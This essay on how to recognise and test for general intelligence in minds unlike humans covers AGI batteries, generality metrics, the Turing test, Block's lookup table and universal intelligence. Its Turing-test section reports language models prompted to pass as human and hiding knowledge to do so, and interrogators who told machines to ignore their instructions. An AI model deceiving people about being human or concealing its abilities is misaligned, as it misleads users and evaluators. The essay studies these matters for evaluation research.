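# Recognising and Testing for General Intelligence Unlike Human Intelligence

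## General intelligence and the problem of an unfamiliar kind

General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and researchers now look for it in other animals and in artificial intelligence (AI), which can differ from us in body, history and way of working. A test that suits one kind of mind may give misleading results for another. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy once a cloth covers it, and concluded that they do not yet understand that hidden objects still exist. Many later researchers have argued that babies understand this much earlier, but fail to search because they forget the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

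The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts the case for people who test AI in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a December 2025 lecture. AI testers are arguably in a worse position than Piaget was. Babies grow into adults, and nobody doubts that adults know a hidden toy still exists, so researchers studying babies at least knew which ability they were looking for. Researchers studying an octopus or a computer program have no such later stage to check against.

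### One agreed example

Humans are the only case of general intelligence that most researchers accept, so test makers start from them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts the test batteries that psychologists give to people. The adapted battery covers ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27 out of 100, and 20 of the points it missed were for seeing and hearing. The battery cannot show whether lacking sight or hearing makes a mind less generally intelligent, because its makers took both abilities from tests for people.

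With humans as the only example, we cannot tell which features any general intelligence must have and which are incidental, belonging to humans for other reasons. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) largely concede this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They too list ten faculties from research on human cognition, and they propose to compare each AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This produces an ability profile, which gives a separate score for each ability rather than one total. But they think that some aspects of human cognition probably do not matter for artificial systems, and that those systems probably have cognitive processes that humans lack. Testers can drop an item that turns out to be irrelevant, but it is much harder to write one for an ability that no test writer has.

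*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that even human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player of all time, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. We call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has enough of these, and that people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems but feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

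Much of this disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means. If it comes in degrees, humans can have much of it without having all of it. Their blind spots still matter, though, because the people who write the tests have them.

### Generality and capability

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) hold in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that general intelligence comes in degrees. They treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's mathematical formula and to Chollet's definition based on efficiency of learning. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. Even a very simple creature that uses information has a little, and no finite creature succeeds everywhere. A person, for example, does badly in the deep sea, in the Earth's crust or in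 the middle of the sky. They also deny that anyone can combine all these goals and environments into a single scale without weighting them arbitrarily. This puts them at odds with some readings of the general factor, the statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests.

The phrase "general intelligence" conflates generality, the range of tasks a system can do, with capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can do. A chess program has very high capability at one task but almost no generality. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that even the best one could not find its way to city hall. A crow does many things moderately well. New Caledonian crows reportedly make hooked tools to catch insects, and Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, cite evidence that the crow family solves problems about as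 well as chimpanzees do. A person can do a wider range of tasks than a crow, and harder ones, but still loses to the program at chess.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure an agent's capability and generality separately. They plot the share of problems the agent solves against problem difficulty. The area under the curve is the agent's capability. Its generality is higher the more the curve resembles a single steep drop, where the agent solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it.

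Two imaginary agents can have the same average score over six tasks but differ in generality. The first gets something right on every task, while the second fails two tasks completely. The second is nevertheless more general when generality is measured by how performance varies with difficulty. It solves the easy problems reliably and fails only as they get harder, whereas the first agent's errors fall on easy and hard problems alike and include every problem in one subject area. An assistant that could do a vast range of simple things, and nothing else, would also score high on generality, despite its low capability.

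This approach depends on the scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues allow testers to derive difficulty from the problem itself, for instance from its size or the memory needed to solve it, or from how many other agents succeed. If those agents are all people, the scale reintroduces the human standard.

### What makes a mind unfamiliar

An AI system can behave unlike a person for several reasons, and its substrate is only one of them. Substrate is the physical material and organisation that a mind runs on, such as neurons or computer chips. It affects behaviour starting with how information is taken in. Human vision is sharp and coloured at the centre of gaze and blurry towards the edges, whereas a machine may receive an image that is equally sharp all over. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a person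 and a machine looking at the same photograph may therefore be processing different images.

A system's training history is what it encountered while learning. A person's consists of childhood and schooling, preceded by evolution, while a language model, a program that learns to produce text, is trained on an immense quantity of writing. Different histories can make minds unfamiliar to each other even when they share the same substrate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a hunter-gatherer's intelligence will seem less familiar to someone from a rich industrial society than a neighbour's does.

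The training goal is what the learning process rewarded. Language models first learn to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, and this affects the errors they make later. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more errors on a task when the right answer was an improbable string of words than on an equivalent task with a probable answer. A system trained to sort the same texts by author would presumably make different errors.

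Distinguishing these causes limits what we can conclude from an odd result. If retraining on the same chips removes the oddity, the substrate did not cause it. One strange error by one language model is therefore weak evidence about what computers can do. Today's AI differs from us in all three ways, which is why Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it the strangest intelligence that humans have yet encountered. Octopuses, by contrast, need to find food and mates as we do.

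A mind can resemble ours outwardly or inwardly. A system is outwardly human-like if it acts as a person would on tasks that call for intelligence, and inwardly human-like if it reaches the result by the same mechanisms. A pocket calculator gets the same total as a careful clerk, but by a different mechanism. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only outward likeness. The definition of general intelligence requires neither kind of likeness, so a system might in principle lack both and still achieve a great many goals.

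Behaviour sometimes reveals what kind of system produced it. A pattern in successes, errors, speed or strategy that does this is called a behavioural signature. Image-recognition programs label ordinary photographs much as people do, but a slight alteration to the picture can cause errors unlike any a person would make. In one of Firestone's examples, the program's answer changes from "orange" to "power drill".

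### Having an ability and showing it

Competence is having an ability, and performance is showing it on a particular test. Either can occur without the other. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and another who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Undeserved failures often result from auxiliary demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Someone who cannot do a long multiplication in their head may be able to do it easily with pen and paper, because the mental version also requires remembering all the intermediate figures.

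Researchers who study babies and animals have learned to remove such demands from their tests. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent thought for gravity, but that may only reflect poor control of their hands. So psychologists showed them puppet shows and timed how long they looked. The babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Removing these demands can also confirm a deficit, and Firestone gives that outcome equal weight. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unable to form English sounds, so one team raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. His failure is stronger evidence of a deficit than the silence of a chimpanzee that grew up near English speakers, because signing does not depend on the vocal tract.

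*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* gives three preconditions for a fair comparison involving animals: an animal must be able to perceive the materials, be able to handle them, and be motivated enough to take part. Motivation is easy to overlook. In the mirror test for self-recognition, for example, an animal may ignore the mark on its body simply because the mark does not bother it. Giving several species the same task therefore does not guarantee that they face the same test, as *Thinking Animals*, a 2012 book review, warns.

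Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure in the people or systems that take it. A written driving test may work well enough for learners who also practise on the road, but it measures only memory in someone who has memorised the handbook and never sat in a car. Tests of AI often run the same risk. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks, 38.2% used material from human exams and other existing sources. Such material reflects human limits. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it does not predict how well the model would handle larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks also required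 answers in a set format, an auxiliary demand that can itself be hard for a model to meet.

### Two opposite errors

The anthropomorphic error is to credit a system with a human ability because it looks or sounds human. Mitchell illustrates this with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signifies terror, and the robot's is produced by a program that has classified someone else's face.

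The opposite, anthropocentric error is to deny that a system has an ability because it lacks a human trait that the ability does not need. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two forms of this error and suspect that researchers make it partly out of a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphism. Psychologists studying people question whether both good and bad results reflect competence, while researchers testing language models mostly question the good ones.

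Millière and Rathkopf call one form "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failed test always means a missing competence. Their clearest example is an early comparison in which people handled sentences with clauses nested inside clauses better than language models did. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

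Almost any failure can be excused this way, so each excuse needs to be checked. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the extra demand lowers performance, and whether it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. The second condition can be hard to apply. Language models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does PQR become?", but much worse when Martha Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this to show that the models lacked robust analogical reasoning. The original researchers replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which the models did poorly. The two teams disagree about whether counting along an unfamiliar alphabet is part of the analogy or a side task, and this can't be settled from the scores alone.

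"Mechanistic chauvinism", the other form, is the refusal to count an ability as a real competence because its mechanism is not human. Millière and Rathkopf say that a network can add if it has learned a procedure that works on any numbers, even if people use a different procedure. A giant table of memorised sums could not add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. They treat mechanism as evidence of how far an ability extends, whether or not it resembles the human one.

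Millière and Rathkopf agree that the search for intelligence in models has to begin with the human case, but they resist making human traits a requirement. One might object that the human standard is the only proper one, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and the models learned from human writing. But if the definition of a competence includes the biological material that carries it out, a computer fails by definition, and no experiment could bear on the matter. That argument seems right, but it leaves open which human traits belong in the definition and which are incidental.

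### The kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on that problem. What would each of them show about a mind unlike ours?

- Thought experiments: could any amount of behaviour be enough, if the mechanism behind it might be anything at all?
- Mathematical definitions: does leaving humans out of the definition also keep them out of the test?
- Experiments on animals and on organisms without brains: which abilities turn up in bodies unlike ours, and how many of the failures come from the apparatus?
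- Experiments on AI systems: when a system makes an error that no person would make, is an ability missing or is the route different?
- Statistical studies: do abilities that go together in people also go together in machines?
- Inspection of mechanisms: can researchers recognise a general method when it is not a human one?
- The record of systems in use: how far does success extend beyond the settings that people have arranged for it?

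## Thought experiments on whether behaviour can show intelligence

### The imitation game

Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a mind purely by its behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator talks to one machine and one person and has to pick out the person.

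The players type their answers so that their bodies and voices are hidden. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The questions can come from almost any field, and his samples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The imagined player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once.

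That remark leads Turing to the objection that a machine might do something we ought to call thinking but that is "very different from what a man does". He calls this objection very strong, but sets it aside because it need not trouble us if someone does build a machine that plays the game well. Success would be enough to show thinking, while failure would leave the question open. This is a fair reply if the aim is to establish that machines can think, but it doesn't help us judge a machine that fails, as a mind unlike ours probably would.

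### The seagull test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French agrees that anything able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent. But he argues that nothing could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do.

Robert French imagines a northern island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight, but a thrown pebble also moves through the air, a balloon also stays up, and a penguin also has wings and feathers. They decide instead to track a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and to certify the machine only if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles fail this test, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers can fairly say that they never claimed a failure proves anything, but their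 test only detects flying like a Nordic seagull. Like anyone who tests for general intelligence, they have one agreed example and can't tell which of its features are necessary and which are incidental.

French thinks an interrogator could pick out a human just as easily by asking "subcognitive" questions, whose answers reveal the unconscious associations a person builds up over a lifetime. One question asks the players to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible the made-up word "Flugly" is as a child's name for a favourite teddy bear. To an English speaker it suggests "ugly", but also "snugly" and "cuddly", and even ugliness is rather endearing in something a child loves. Most people would therefore find it a plausible name for a bear, though not for a glamorous film star. "Flugblogs" starts with the same syllable but would be a terrible name for a breakfast cereal.

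The interrogator first asks a group of people 50 to 100 such questions and averages their ratings. Both players then answer the same questions, and the one whose ratings are closer to the average is almost certainly the human.

French thinks that forbidding such questions would leave very little worth asking. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places" contains only everyday words, but to answer as a person would, a player has to know that children hide in heaps of autumn leaves. Drawing analogies and stretching categories depend on the same associations, and a test of intelligence surely ought to include those abilities. The associations also depend on the body. French describes a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways quite differently, and a careful interrogator could detect the difference in its answers.

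The position of a being's eyes is not essential to its intelligence. A being with eyes on its knees might be as good as any of us at reaching its goals in unfamiliar places, yet it would lose the imitation game. An examiner who relied on the game could therefore fail to recognise a general intelligence of another kind. French thinks that any intelligence needs some network of overlapping associations, but not necessarily the human one. Ten years later, French (2000) called the game "too hard and too anthropocentric" to be a reasonable test of machine intelligence in general.

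His separate claim that only a human life could supply the human associations can be tested by experiment. In 2001 Turney reported that a simple program could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind. Language models have since learned from far more text, using much better methods than counting.

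### Machines that pass

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tried the game on several of these models. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human the interrogator had to identify. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 of these games.

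Some models received short instructions saying that this was a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the interrogator they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

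| Machine | Persona | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 beat the real person in nearly three-quarters of games with the persona, but in only about a third without it. The undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific participants, against whom the win rates of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa without a persona were not reliably below 50%. Turing had forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 without a persona were right 64% of the time, so even that version meets his forecast, though about 25 years later than he predicted.

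The 15-minute column comes from a replication with 205 new participants and 396 games, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. Both models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant. In earlier three-party experiments with older models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen have not yet used expert interrogators or paid people extra for correct answers, and either might change the result.

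The persona instructions changed GPT-4.5's manner and doubled its win rate, but presumably gave it no new ability to reason, remember or plan. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA by any ordinary standard, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA. The interrogators were mostly not looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about style, such as a typing error, and some chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude. One of the more reliable grounds for judging a player human was that it did not know something, so a machine now has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, much as Turing's player gave a wrong answer to a sum.

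Jones and Bergen doubt that tricks of style could be the whole explanation, since in this version of the game a machine has to seem more human than an actual person. That argument is not very strong if most interrogators go by style. They also suggest that the humans might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. On one interpretation they offer, the game tests humanlikeness rather than intelligence, or more exactly how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person. A pass shows that a machine can keep up an unscripted conversation with a stranger for several minutes, which takes some command of language and everyday knowledge, but not how well it would do at other tasks or whether it produces its replies as a person would.

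French predicted that questions about human experience would expose a machine that had never been in love or felt the wind on its face, but these questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate human answers to them because people have written so much about these experiences. The most successful interrogators typed something odd, such as nonsense words, or ordered the machine to ignore its instructions. But few people tried this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. The experiment did not test French's full procedure, which uses ratings from a group of people polled beforehand, so that procedure might still work.

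### The machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum, who invented the conversation program ELIZA, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore takes the judge out of the test. He grants that we could somehow define a sensible reply without relying on anyone's opinion, but argues that even a machine with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type need not be intelligent.

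Block's counterexample is a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. A typist can produce only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. An enormous team of programmers lists all those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps by deciding each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and the machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. If the machine makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun and wrote it down, so Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

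Block extends the argument to robots. If an intelligent being's senses can register only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every possible history of sights and sounds. A robot that used this list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation. Unlike the earlier table of memorised sums, Block's table has no gaps that a questioner could find within the hour, so we would have to look inside the machine to discover that it uses a table.

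Block can still accept that a mind might work differently from ours. He imagines Martians who contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, but who turn out, when psychologists study them, to think by very different methods from ours. He says that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent. He admits that he cannot say exactly what the table lacks. He calls it "richness" of processing, and suggests that it may have something to do with general principles for learning and solving problems. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, places the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its inner process.

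Most people's first objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block himself roughly estimates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity should be impossible even in imagination.

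The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a physically possible lookup table could keep up a conversation. If conversation carries β bits of information per second, there are about 2<sup>βt</sup> possible conversations of t seconds, so a machine that can store N bits runs out after roughly log<sub>2</sub>(N)/β seconds. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, puts β at about 16.7, based on 200 spoken words a minute. Each extra second of talk therefore makes the table about 100,000 times larger. He assumes a storage density far above any realistic one, with one bit in every cube with sides of about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres. At that density, a table as big as the universe would last about 37 seconds. The limit falls to 27 seconds, or about 90 words, because the machine must also fetch each reply in time and no signal travels faster than light.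 A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last less than six seconds, which Shieber says in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) is too short to count as a Turing test.

Block's counterexample to a definition of intelligence stands whatever the size of the lookup table, but the size matters a great deal to someone assessing an actual system, because it rules out one possible explanation of the system's behaviour. Six seconds of speech is about 20 words. The median conversation in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games ran to 22 messages and was almost certainly longer, so GPT-5 was not looking up complete conversations in a table.

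Some philosophers go further and argue that any program small enough to exist would need much of what we expect to find in a mind. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes this argument, which began as a response to John Searle. These philosophers regard the giant table as a philosophical fiction. If a compact program passed the test, they argue, the only explanation for its compactness would be that it had abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but hesitates to endorse it, because it would make whether a program has a mind depend on how efficiently it uses its resources. He also notes that we can prove little about the minimum time or memory a program would need to pass.

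Block himself replies that a machine could cheat with fewer resources. People in a long test would get bored, ramble and misread questions, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would presumably do best at small talk, the favourite strategy of Jones and Bergen's interrogators.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed to save the behavioural definition by requiring that the machine reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that if the machine only has to postpone this explosion until the test is over, his hybrid may count as intelligent. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not count, because our brains may only postpone it. Anyone who adds such a requirement also accepts that what goes on inside the machine matters.

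### A voice on the radio

A different thought experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argued that some current AI is generally intelligent. They rejected the requirement that an intelligent system have a body, writing that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio. Two readers quote and criticise the passage in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

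An alien would do very badly at the imitation game, because it was never a human child and has never hidden in a heap of leaves, and a few of French's questions would expose this. If it answered hard questions well, though, most of us would readily call it intelligent despite its strangeness. This suggests that we are willing to judge by competence rather than likeness to humans when we have no reason to expect a human.

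But the alien and Block's table could send exactly the same messages, so we need a reason to credit one with intelligence and not the other. Block's comparison with a two-way radio gives part of the reason. A radio emits sensible replies, but the intelligence behind them belongs to the person at the other end. Similarly, the intelligence behind the table's replies belongs to its programmers, who finished their work before the conversation began. Barring an extraordinary coincidence, sensible replies to arbitrary questions show that there was intelligence somewhere in their history. If we discovered that the alien signal came from a table, we would have been wrong only about where the intelligence was.

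The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the comments at Daily Nous, regards the step from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which ought to take account of everything we know. In a grocery store we can tell at a glance that something is fruit, but a glance would no longer be enough if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, the same behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in an alien than in a computer, because the alien has presumably evolved, somewhat as we did, whereas a large team of engineers built the computer.

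Maudlin's principle seems right, but it does not favour the alien as clearly as he thinks. Someone listening to a radio signal does not know that the sender evolved, since it could be a machine that has outlived its makers. The fact that engineers built a system is suspicious only when they may have given it a way to produce the replies without the ability. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs need not be larger than the universe. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

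Another commenter, Daniel Story, grants that the alien might be intelligent but doubts that it would have general intelligence, because it lacks some human abilities, such as control of movement. Whether or not general intelligence requires those abilities, a radio link provides no evidence about abilities that never affect the messages.

Behaviour is evidence of intelligence only to the extent that it is more probable if the system is intelligent than if it is not. A moving description of falling in love is weak evidence when it comes from a language model, because the model learned from many such descriptions written by people. A correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved before is much stronger evidence, whether from a model or an alien, because no programmer or author could have supplied the answer in advance. A specialised program might still solve one such problem by a method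 that is useless for anything else, as chess programs do in chess. To rule that out, we would need to see the same system succeed at many unrelated problems.

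## Mathematical definitions that do not refer to humans

A mathematical definition can state in advance which problems count towards general intelligence, and how much each one counts. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to do this without mentioning people. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarised what these had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this summary into a formula that applies equally to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot.

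### Universal intelligence

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. An agent is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. How the rule works inside makes no difference, so π could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

The environment, μ, receives each action and sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps the coins. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent player would eventually notice if they were biased and change the guess.

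V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. They use rewards because a tester can't explain a goal in words to a dog, or to a machine that may not understand language. As researchers who train animals with food know, a low score may mean that the subject could not solve the problem, or only that it never worked out what the problem was.

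The sum, Σ, runs over every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a very high K, because no description of them is much shorter than the full list.

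Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. If simple environments have more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will score better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One of Legg and Hutter's own arguments for the razor relies on intelligence tests written by people, in which 10 is the correct answer.

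A complex environment can be easy. For example, it might give the full reward whatever the agent does. Υ also combines generality and capability in one number, whereas the 2021 measure of generality was designed to keep them separate.

Legg and Hutter check the formula on agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, also scores very low, because it excels in one environment with a small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. An agent that merely keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the best-rewarded action, scores higher than Deep Blue. If its table also covers the step before, the agent can learn a game that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down". If it also looks two rewards ahead, it can learn to climb a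 playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding down next brings sixteen times the reward for sitting at the bottom at that moment.

AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score by construction. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for signals from human senses.

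A lookup table like Block's could also score very high if it were large enough to cover many environments. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent gets its results from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

### Why nobody can compute the score

One could try to find K by running every program, beginning with the shortest, and waiting for one that produces the right output. But some programs run forever, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually stop. A short program that has been running for a year might still produce that output. The search can therefore show that K is at most some number, but in general it can't show that no shorter program exists.

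No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and it was 10,000 bits long. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million. Such a string must exist, since there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would have printed a string that no program of under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

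Legg and Hutter regard this as a difficulty for testers, not a fault in the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but the definition still specifies what statisticians' imperfect tests are meant to detect. Similarly, a tester could estimate Υ by trying the agent in a large sample of environments generated from random programs.

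### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it, so K is always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program but has its own programming language. An operation that takes one instruction in one language may take pages of code in another.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 2, 3 and 4 on one reference machine and 4, 3 and 2 on another. Agent A does very well in the first environment and badly in the others, while agent B does the reverse.

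| Environment | Weight, machine 1 | Weight, machine 2 | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.0125 = 0.2625, and agent B scores 0.075 + 0.1125 + 0.05625 = 0.24375. A is slightly more intelligent, even though B does better in two of the three environments. On machine 2, the agents behave in exactly the same way, but A scores 0.13125 and B scores 0.35625, so B is far ahead.

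The choice of reference machine can greatly change the weight Υ gives an environment, because Υ has K in the exponent. Any reference machine can imitate any other with the right translation program, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of that program. A difference of a hundred bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long strings. In Υ, however, a translation program of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024, and one of 100 bits by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. These changes matter most for the environments with the shortest programs, which also dominate the score. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's Υ.

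Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how much a bad choice of weighting can distort the scores. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 for ever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 for ever. The rules allow a weighting that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it happens to begin with the right action and below 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do.

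Leike and Hutter can give AIXI itself a score close to zero by choosing which action leads to hell. They can also find a weighting under which any given agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can. They conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

These choices are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. That may well be true, but nobody has found a neutral way to decide which machines are natural. Requiring a short translation program between the chosen machine and a standard one would still leave someone to choose the standard. Markus Müller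 tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

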